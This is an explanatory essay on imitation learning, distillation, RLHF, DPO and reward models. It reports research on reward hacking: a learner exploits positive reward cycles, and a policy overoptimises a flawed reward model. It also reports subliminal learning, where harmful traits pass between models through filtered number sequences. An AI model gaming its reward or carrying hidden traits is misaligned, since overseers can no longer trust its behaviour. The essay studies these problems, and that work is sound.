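John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about supervised fine-tuning in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model to a store of facts and fine-tuning to learning how to use them. If the model already has the fact that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training it to answer a question about the film's genre teaches it to report facts it has. If it has no facts about the Han Solo film, training it to answer "Solo" teaches it to answer without the facts it needs. The people who write the training answers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has.

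Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argues that training a model on answers it doesn't know can teach it to make things up. The model might only memorise those answers, which would do little harm, but developers want it to generalise from its training examples, and here that means learning to invent an answer when it doesn't know one. Adding some "I don't know" answers helps only if they match the gaps in the model's knowledge. Otherwise, the model may learn to refuse questions it could have answered. Goldberg concludes that truthful answers require reinforcement learning, where the model tries its own answers and gets a low score for invented ones.

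A reader objected under Goldberg's post that, in OpenAI's results, the early instruction-following model InstructGPT hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than it did either before fine-tuning or after reinforcement learning. This is a fair challenge to the broad claim that fine-tuning makes hallucination worse. But those results came from tasks where the model should answer from a supplied text, while Schulman's argument is about answers from memory.

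Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested a language model's answers from memory. They asked it simple questions based on Wikipedia, such as the capital of a country, repeating each one many times with different example questions in the prompt. They kept the facts that the model consistently got right and those it never got right. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning, counting wrong answers as hallucinations.

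The main model had 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%, so the drop came from learning unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

Self-distillation prevented most of it. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass through the data and froze a copy. They then trained on everything, with an added penalty for moving away from the frozen copy's output probabilities:

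$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{frozen}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The penalty cut the loss on old facts from about 15 percentage points to about 2, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% without it. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost 11 to 12 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 2 to 3 with self-distillation.

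### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

To find the cause, the researchers then invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. Learning a million facts with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points. With random identifiers, that accuracy fell by at most 4 points, however many facts the model learned.

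Interference between similar facts would explain why realistic names did more damage than random identifiers. The researchers also made names of intermediate similarity, and the losses after 10,000 facts rose with similarity, as they expected: 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for mixtures, and 10.3 for realistic names. If fine-tuning had instead taught the model to answer regardless of what it knows, both kinds of name should have done similar damage, because the model knew nothing about either and learned to answer every question about both. A shortage of storage space would not explain the difference either, since the number of new facts was the same.

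Their mathematical account treats the model's memory as pairing a vector $k$ for each name with a vector $u$ for each answer. Learning that a new place is in country $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old place by roughly

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle\, \langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two names' vectors overlap. If Bergadena's vector is close to Milan's, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. After enough such examples, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". The random identifiers overlap much less with Milan, so training on them does much less harm.

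Interference convincingly explains the loss of old knowledge that Kaplan and colleagues measured. But Schulman and Goldberg worried mostly about questions the model could never have answered, like the month of the merger, and the study does not test whether fine-tuning makes a model more likely to make up answers to those. That habit could also depend on what a question looks like. A model might learn to make up countries for strings like Loc_fcfb46ee and still behave normally when asked about Milan. There is also some evidence that models copy habits from fine-tuning, because their invented answers tend to resemble the fine-tuning answers to questions that were unfamiliar to them.

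The experiments also used only fairly small models without long reasoning, and mostly one-line facts. The researchers found the same pattern with a realistic set of 15,000 instructions, where ordinary fine-tuning lost 7.4 points from the peak and self-distillation lost 1.7. That result is based on 229 test questions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an entirely theoretical paper, attributes much of hallucination to how developers score answers after pretraining. If "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, guessing can never lower the score. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ should then answer only if $p > k/(1+k)$. With $k = 0$ it should always guess, and with $k = 3$ it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Imitation has no such penalty for wrong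 answers, so the learner says "I don't know" only where its teacher did.

### The brake light

Even a learner with all the information it needs may use the wrong part of it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A learner that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings of the driver very well, but on the road the light comes on only after the learner brakes, so the learner may not brake for a pedestrian. A learner that can't see the dashboard has to watch the road and drives better.

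They call this *causal misidentification*, though it is more commonly known as causal confusion. Ordinary validation doesn't catch it, because the light still goes with braking in recordings the learner hasn't seen. The relationship breaks only when the learner takes over driving.

De Haan and colleagues ran experiments on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained two copies of the same network on the same demonstrations, but one copy also saw the teacher's previous action, which appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen in the Atari games. Both copies predicted the teacher's actions almost perfectly, but the copy with the extra information needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted the teacher's actions better on held-out data.

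*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that these tests were simplified, with a misleading cue added by hand. But the cue also occurs naturally, because a learner that sees its recent history can usually work out what it just did. If a driver changes what her feet are doing in only 2% of video frames, a policy that always repeats the last action is right 98% of the time, yet a stationary car that follows it will never start moving.

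De Haan and colleagues also reproduced results from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, in which a learner drove in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with or without a record of the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the teacher (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

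The learner with the history predicted the teacher better but drove worse. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, but nobody checked which inputs the network relied on, so it could have another cause.

As a solution, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, so they picked subsets at random during training. They then ran the network with different subsets and used the total reward to work out which inputs to keep. On a simulated hopping robot this took tens of attempts, compared with about 1,500 for GAIL. However, this method needs a reward, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. They also tried asking the teacher about the situations where the network's actions differed most between subsets. This helped in the two control tasks but not in the Atari games.

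Real robots have the same problem. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf, and the right way to pull depended on whether another book was lying on top. The demonstrations happened to link a white background with pulling horizontally, so the robot often pulled that way when the background was white, even with a book on top, and the top book fell. It succeeded 44% of the time. The researchers estimated which demonstrations were causing failures, filtered out half the data, and raised success to 84%. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where the teacher was looking, which give the learner some information about her reasons as well as her actions.

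### Copying a teacher model's faults

An imitator also copies what nobody meant to teach, such as the editor's misreadings. These unintended lessons can be less obvious when the teacher is another language model.

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to get similar abilities cheaply. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that human raters judged about 70% of such a model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but on tests of factual knowledge and other skills that the training data did not cover well, they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. More imitation data didn't help much, but starting from a larger model did. These models are now old, and later distillation has transferred real skill, as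 the Qwen3 results in mathematics show. The study is still a good reason not to judge an imitating model by how much it sounds like its teacher.

A learner can also match its teacher too closely. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) used one model as an "oracle" to represent the behaviour they wanted. They trained a second model to imitate the oracle, which it did imperfectly, and then trained a third to imitate the second. When they reused a fixed set of texts for many rounds, the third model kept getting closer to its teacher but eventually moved further from the oracle, because it was learning the teacher's errors. This did not happen when they kept generating new texts during training, and more varied prompts also helped.

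In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to learner through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with obvious bad associations, such as 666.

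The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and learner came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carried no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. A short calculation shows why the shared origin matters. Suppose the learner starts from parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher's are $\theta_0 + \Delta_T$, where $\Delta_T$ is a small change that includes the trait. On any text, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how outputs respond to parameters. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes the learner by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$, so

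$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \,\| J \Delta_T \|^2 \geq 0$$

The learner's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. Their result covers only small steps from a shared starting point, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. But it means that developers who filter a teacher model's outputs for bad content can't assume they have also removed its bad traits.

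### Can an imitator beat its teacher?

According to Arbital, the imitation scheme that GAIL later resembled can never do better than its expert. Christiano thinks imitation can still be useful for going beyond human ability, because the expert can use AI systems while demonstrating. The learner would then copy a person with AI help, who may be far more capable than a person alone. Christiano leaves open how far this could go.

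A learner can also outperform the experts it imitates without the experts getting any help. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict moves in online chess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500.

The trick was in how the models chose their moves. Suppose that in some position, 40% of players find the right move and the other 60% are spread evenly over six different blunders. A faithful copy finds the right move 40% of the time, just like the players. But developers can lower the *temperature* $\tau$, a setting that makes likely choices likelier:

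$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}$$

At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. At $\tau = 0.5$ the model finds the right move 73% of the time, and at $\tau = 0.1$ it almost always does. In effect, the players vote on each move, and the model plays the move with the most votes. No single player can match this, because each makes some blunders that most of the others would avoid.

This gain requires the lower temperature. For a single decision, a faithful copy of a group earns the group's average reward, which can't exceed the reward of its best member.

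The vote also works only if the players make different mistakes. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a model at low temperature falls for it every time, which is worse than copying them faithfully. The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay them, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the games. For the same reason, lowering the temperature might remove the editor's occasional slips, but it would make her regular misreadings more frequent. It would not help with the merger either, because if the article gives no clue about the month, the model's most likely answer is no better than the others.

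## Turning judgements into a training signal

The editor can also judge the machine's summaries instead of writing her own. A training algorithm needs numbers, so researchers have to convert judgements such as "good" into numerical form. They have treated a teacher's "good" as a reward to add up, a label to predict, a comment on the learner's habits, or evidence about which action is right. The same praise can produce quite different behaviour depending on which interpretation the algorithm uses.

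### Praise as a reward

The simplest approach feeds the teacher's reactions straight into reinforcement learning, and according to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) this is how researchers first used them. "Good" becomes +1, "bad" becomes −1, and the learner looks for the behaviour with the largest total:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k f_{t+k}$$

Here $f_t$ is the feedback at step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later feedback count for less.

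*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a dog called Fido to show what can go wrong. His owner wants him to follow the garden path into the house, so she gives him a biscuit for every step towards it. Suppose the house is four steps away, a biscuit is worth 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. Walking straight in earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 \approx 3.4$. Stepping forward and back forever earns a biscuit on every other step, which comes to $1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + \dots \approx 5.3$, so a dog that maximises this total never goes inside.

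This is a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of behaviour that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward. The owner can remove it by rewarding only Fido's arrival, or by punishing backward steps heavily enough. But then she is designing a reward function, which giving feedback was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Praise as a label

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that the teacher has already done the adding up. When Fido's owner praises a step, she has its later consequences in mind. The learner therefore only needs to predict her reaction to each action and take the action with the best prediction:

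$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s, a')$$

In their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the learner uses supervised learning to fit a function $\hat{H}$ that predicts the teacher's feedback. Under TAMER, Fido walks straight home, because the predicted feedback for a backward step is low and he ignores the biscuits that step would make possible.

The learner still has to work out which action a reaction refers to. In Tetris, pieces fall slowly enough for people to judge each placement. In Mountain Car, where a car rocks between two hills to gain momentum, the program acts about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond. Knox and Stone therefore spread each reaction over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

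Nine people used feedback to train programs to play Tetris, and the programs cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. A genetic algorithm eventually cleared 586,103 lines, but it needed 3,000 games and made no progress in the first 500. So human feedback made learning much faster, but the final player wasn't especially good. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program's play any further.

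TAMER works best if the teacher reacts to the same action in the same way throughout. Knox and Stone suspected that teachers instead expect more as the learner improves, but they had not tested this.

### Praise for doing better than usual

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did test it. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. In the earlier rounds, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, some took the shortest route around them, and some took a longer route around them. In the last round, every dog took that same longer route.

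People praised or punished the same first step of the detour depending on what the dog had done before. On a scale from −50 to 50, where negative values are punishment and positive values are praise, the average reaction was +9.8 in the group whose dog had behaved badly, −18.3 in the group whose dog had taken the detour, and −10.8 in the group whose dog had taken the best route.

The researchers built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around this finding. It treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action:

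$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as usual, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose crossing the green is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 5 − 0 = +5 for a dog that always crosses the green, and 5 − 10 = −5 for a dog that always takes the best route. For a dog that already always takes the detour, the advantage is 0, so praise should fade as a habit forms.

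COACH uses the feedback $f$ to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly, with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged, so fading praise does no harm. In TAMER, fading praise would count as evidence that the action had become worse, and MacGlashan and colleagues warn that this can make the agent unlearn good behaviour.

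The dog experiment supports the idea that people judge against past behaviour, but it doesn't fit the advantage formula closely. Under the formula, a dog that repeats its usual detour should get a reaction of about zero. Instead, people punished it at least as harshly as a dog that had got worse, though the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. People may have been comparing the dog both with its past behaviour and with what they had asked it to do.

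The original convergence argument for COACH covers the basic update above, but the practical version adds an *eligibility trace*, a running record that applies feedback to earlier actions as well. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave suboptimally even with advantage feedback, the kind it was designed for. They proposed an episodic variant and proved that it converges whether the teacher's feedback represents rewards, advantages or the correct policy.

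### Praise as evidence

Teachers also make mistakes, and an algorithm can allow for them by treating each "good" as uncertain evidence that the action was right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), took this approach. Suppose a teacher's labels are correct with probability $C$, her errors are independent, and an action is as likely to be right as wrong before she comments. If it has received $\Delta$ more "good" labels than "bad" ones, Bayes' rule gives

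$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.8$, three "good" labels and one "bad" make the action 94% likely to be right. If the teacher is guessing, so that $C = 0.5$, the same labels leave the probability at 50%. Adding the labels up as rewards would give +2 in both cases. Griffith and colleagues say their method works well with infrequent and inconsistent feedback.

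A teacher's silence can also be evidence of whether an action was right. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) treat feedback as communication that depends on the teacher's strategy, and some teachers convey something by giving no feedback. Suppose a teacher praises 70% of right actions, scolds 10% of wrong ones and otherwise stays silent. Her silence follows 30% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones, so if right and wrong actions are equally common, an action she met with silence is three times as likely to be wrong as right. Silence from a teacher who often scolds wrong actions and rarely praises right ones suggests that the action was right.

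TAMER ignores silence because the teacher may have stopped paying attention or left. This caution is reasonable, since a learner that misjudges the teacher's style will misread every silence. To interpret silence, the learner must assume something about how the teacher's judgement of an action determines what feedback she gives, if any. That assumption is a simple model of the teacher, although the learner uses it to infer which action is right rather than what the teacher values.

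### How people teach a virtual dog

Ho and colleagues tested whether people's feedback suits a learner that maximises reward or one that treats reactions as signs of the right action. They used a nine-tile garden with four tiles of flowerbed and a path to a house. A dog had to reach the house in four steps without leaving the path.

In the first experiment, 39 people reacted to single steps taken by 24 dogs, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. For 36 of the 39, the feedback contained at least one positive reward cycle. Some cycles mixed praise with punishment, so the researchers asked each person which mixtures a dog would prefer to nothing, and used those answers instead of their own judgement to decide which cycles were positive.

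People taught in different ways. One group of 15 mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another group of 16 rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, which neither theory had predicted. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

A teacher who thinks in terms of incentives might start with generous rewards and withdraw them once the dog has learned. To test this, the researchers programmed a dog to improve over several days, whatever feedback it got. People rewarded it less as it improved, but they still rewarded the intermediate steps after seven perfect days. By then, the one cycle they tested no longer clearly earned a net positive reward, so the evidence that such cycles last is weaker than the evidence that they occur early on.

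They then had 180 people train real learning algorithms. People taught all of them to stay on the path, but only the learners that treated feedback as a sign reliably learned to enter the house. The reward maximisers kept collecting praise on the path, and people did not reduce it in response. Simulated teachers that rewarded arrival and punished mistakes taught all the reward maximisers successfully, so these learners could learn the task. The broad pattern was the same when the learners never explored at random and when they appeared as children instead of dogs.

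The cartoon dog's task in a nine-tile garden has little in common with most jobs a developer would want done, and professional animal trainers might teach differently. But most people who give feedback to machines are not professional trainers, so developers shouldn't assume a learner can safely add up their praise.

### From praise to comparisons

TAMER and COACH both need a person to watch the learner and react in real time. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed this requirement by having people compare short clips instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces learning from comparisons to two groups working independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, and their paper is the usual starting point for the methods that developers now use on language models.

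The simulated robot gathered about 70 hours of experience while a person made the 900 comparisons for the backflip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand. It worked, but they thought the resulting backflip was much less elegant than the one trained from comparisons.

Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy acted and trained on predicted rewards. The second picked pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and sent them to a person, who could choose one, call them equal or decline to compare them. The third refitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. To choose informative pairs, the researchers trained several reward models and looked for clips on which the models' predictions differed, but this made the results worse in some tasks.

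With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder. After 5,500 comparisons, the learner still couldn't beat the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the driving game Enduro, it beat a comparable learner trained on the game's score. People tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, whereas a learner exploring at random rarely passed one and so rarely scored.

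This method again adds up rewards, which was Fido's problem, but the rewards are now estimates rather than the person's raw reactions. The estimates are chosen so that their totals over whole clips match her choices. If she prefers a clip of Fido walking to the door over a clip of him pacing, the fitted rewards should give the walk a higher total. This helps only with the kinds of behaviour she has compared, so it matters that Christiano and colleagues kept asking for new comparisons as the policy changed.

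### Fitting the reward model

For a language model, the standard procedure has four steps:

1. Sample two or more answers to the same prompt, usually from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning.
2. Ask a person which answer is better.
3. Fit a reward model to many such comparisons.
4. Train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

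The reward model is often a pretrained language model too. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The whole answer gets one score, so there are no separately scored steps to loop between.

The Bradley-Terry model connects these scores to the person's choices. If the reward model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ the scores $\hat{r}(x, y_1)$ and $\hat{r}(x, y_2)$, the predicted probability that she prefers $y_1$ is

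$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_1) - \hat{r}(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting means choosing the reward model that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the answer she picked and $y_l$ the one she rejected, the developers minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \hat{r}(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

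Suppose they fit the editor's comparisons and get the score $\hat{r} = 3a + 2c$, where $a$ is how accurate a summary is and $c$ is how confident it sounds. A careful summary with $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$ scores $2.7 + 0.4 = 3.1$. A confident one with $a = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$ scores $1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6$. The difference is 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, so the reward model predicts a 62% chance that the editor prefers the confident summary.

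The term $2c$ comes only from her hurried picks. Without it, the careful summary would lead 2.7 to 1.8, and the model would predict a 71% chance that she prefers it. The fitting procedure worked correctly, because it was meant to predict what she picks.

Now suppose she has time to check this pair and picks the careful summary. The reward model had given this a probability of only 38%. The careful summary is 0.3 higher in accuracy and 0.7 lower in confidence, so a gradient step changes the two weights in proportion to

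$$(1 - 0.38) \times (0.3,\, -0.7) \approx (0.19,\, -0.43)$$

The weight on accuracy rises and the weight on confidence falls. If she had picked the confident summary instead, the weights would have moved the other way by a smaller amount, because the model already gave that choice the higher probability. When the score is linear, as it is here, this procedure is logistic regression on the differences between answers.

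Only the differences between scores affect the fit. Adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 3.6 means nothing by itself. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their rewards before training on them.

They also changed the formula to allow for careless errors. Plain Bradley-Terry predicts that a person will almost never pick the worse clip when the difference is large, but real people sometimes press the wrong key. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which turns a predicted probability $p$ into $0.9p + 0.05$. The editor's 62% becomes 61%, and no prediction can go above 95%. This very simple model of the teacher accounts for slips that are equally likely in either direction, but not for a consistent bias towards confident prose.

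### Training the policy against it

The policy then trains on the objective

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat{r}(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The first term rewards high scores, and the second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference.

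The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people compared. Without the penalty, the policy may drift towards strange answers that score well for reasons unrelated to their quality, which is how overoptimisation happens. Many developers use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

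For a fixed reward model, the best possible policy has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat{r}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for $\hat{r}$ and substituting the result into the objective shows why this policy is the best one. For each prompt, the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

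Suppose the reference policy writes only the two summaries above, each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes the confident one 62% of the time, exactly as often as the reward model predicts the editor would pick it. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes the confident one more than 99% of the time, even though the editor's predicted preference is modest. A strong penalty preserves some of the variety in her judgements, but it also limits how much the policy can improve when the reward model is right.

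### Direct preference optimisation

The same formula makes it possible to skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts by solving it for the reward:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ would be hopeless to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi$, gives a loss that contains no separate reward model:

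$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is therefore ordinary supervised learning on comparisons. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the implied prediction for every pair is 50%. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For the editor's two summaries and $\beta = 0.1$, the implied prediction reaches 62% only when the policy favours the confident summary by about 148 to 1. The two-stage method would reach the same policy.

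The two methods are equivalent only in the ideal case, with enough comparisons and a policy flexible enough to fit them. Plain DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, often written by an earlier model, and never samples new ones from the policy as it learns. The loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers compare, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely even faster. The lost probability goes to answers nobody has judged. A separate reward model takes more compute, but developers can test it on its own and use it to score any number of new answers.

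### Rubrics, reasoning and AI judges

A comparison doesn't record the reason for a choice. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which someone asked several language models who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, but the reason could have been the name, the fuller reply or the advice to check. A reward model has to infer the reason from many other comparisons, and may infer the wrong one.

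One remedy, which became common in 2025, is a written *rubric*, a list of criteria with a number of points for each. A grader, usually a language model, marks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the share of points earned:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The editor might give three points if the article supports every statement in the summary, two if the summary covers the main finding and one if it avoids needless hedging. If both summaries cover the main finding, the careful one scores five points out of six and the confident one scores three. This reverses the order from her hurried comparisons.

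*HealthBench* (2025) tests medical answers against criteria that 262 physicians working with OpenAI wrote for 5,000 conversations, and a language model does the marking. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses such scores to train models in medicine and science. A rubric lets people see the standard, argue about it and correct it. But somebody has to think of the criteria in advance, and graders often discover theirs only while grading. A learner can also satisfy every criterion and still write a poor summary.

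Other developers let the reward model reason before it scores. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University trained a model to write principles for judging answers to the given question, criticise each answer against them, and then give scores. During training, the model received a reward when its scores picked out the answer already labelled as better. Running it several times on the same answers and combining the scores improved its accuracy, but each judgement then takes far more computation than an ordinary reward model's single score.

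A language model that judges in this way is often called an *AI judge*. Developers can prompt one with instructions, or train it on human labels so that its verdicts match people's more closely. It can then cheaply label many more answers than people could, but the extra labels are not new evidence about what people want. If developers train a judge on the editor's comparisons, it can learn to favour confident summaries just as the ordinary reward model did, even though it has plenty of time to check the sources.

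### How well reward models predict people

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) reported that their reward models for InstructGPT predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied the training data 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. The labellers who supplied the data agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted their choices about as well as a fellow labeller's choice would have.

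Part of the gap between 72% and perfect accuracy is unavoidable. If the editor really picks the confident summary 62% of the time, even a perfect reward model will predict her choice on that pair correctly only 62% of the time. Low accuracy can come from a poor reward model, closely matched options or disagreement between people, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

Newer tests use answers with a clearer difference in quality to avoid this. In most of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. When it came out, existing reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. Many of its labels come from checking whether an answer is correct or follows instructions, so a high score shows that a reward model can recognise a good answer, not that it can predict a particular person's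 choice.

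## What annotators' judgements record

Disagreement between people limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. Whether the model should follow the majority depends on why they disagree.

### How often people agree

Researchers measure agreement by giving the same comparison to several annotators, the people they hire to judge answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured it among the labellers who supplied training data and in a second group who supplied none. *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, used students as annotators. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25% agreement instead of the 50% expected with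 two.

| What people compared | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT answers | Training labellers with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT answers | Second group with each other | 77% |
| Two summaries | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| Two summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Two summaries | Labellers with researchers | 77% |
| Chatbot answers, for helpfulness | Students with each other | 70% |
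| Chatbot answers, for harmlessness | Students with each other | 86% |
| Research reports | Experts with each other | 71% |
| Four summaries | Researchers with each other | about 60% |
| Four summaries | Researchers with labellers | 46% |

The figures for two summaries come from Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers agreed with the researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Careless labellers therefore can't explain most of the disagreement. The InstructGPT team screened its first group of labellers but not its second, and labellers in the second group agreed with each other more often, so screening didn't guarantee higher agreement.

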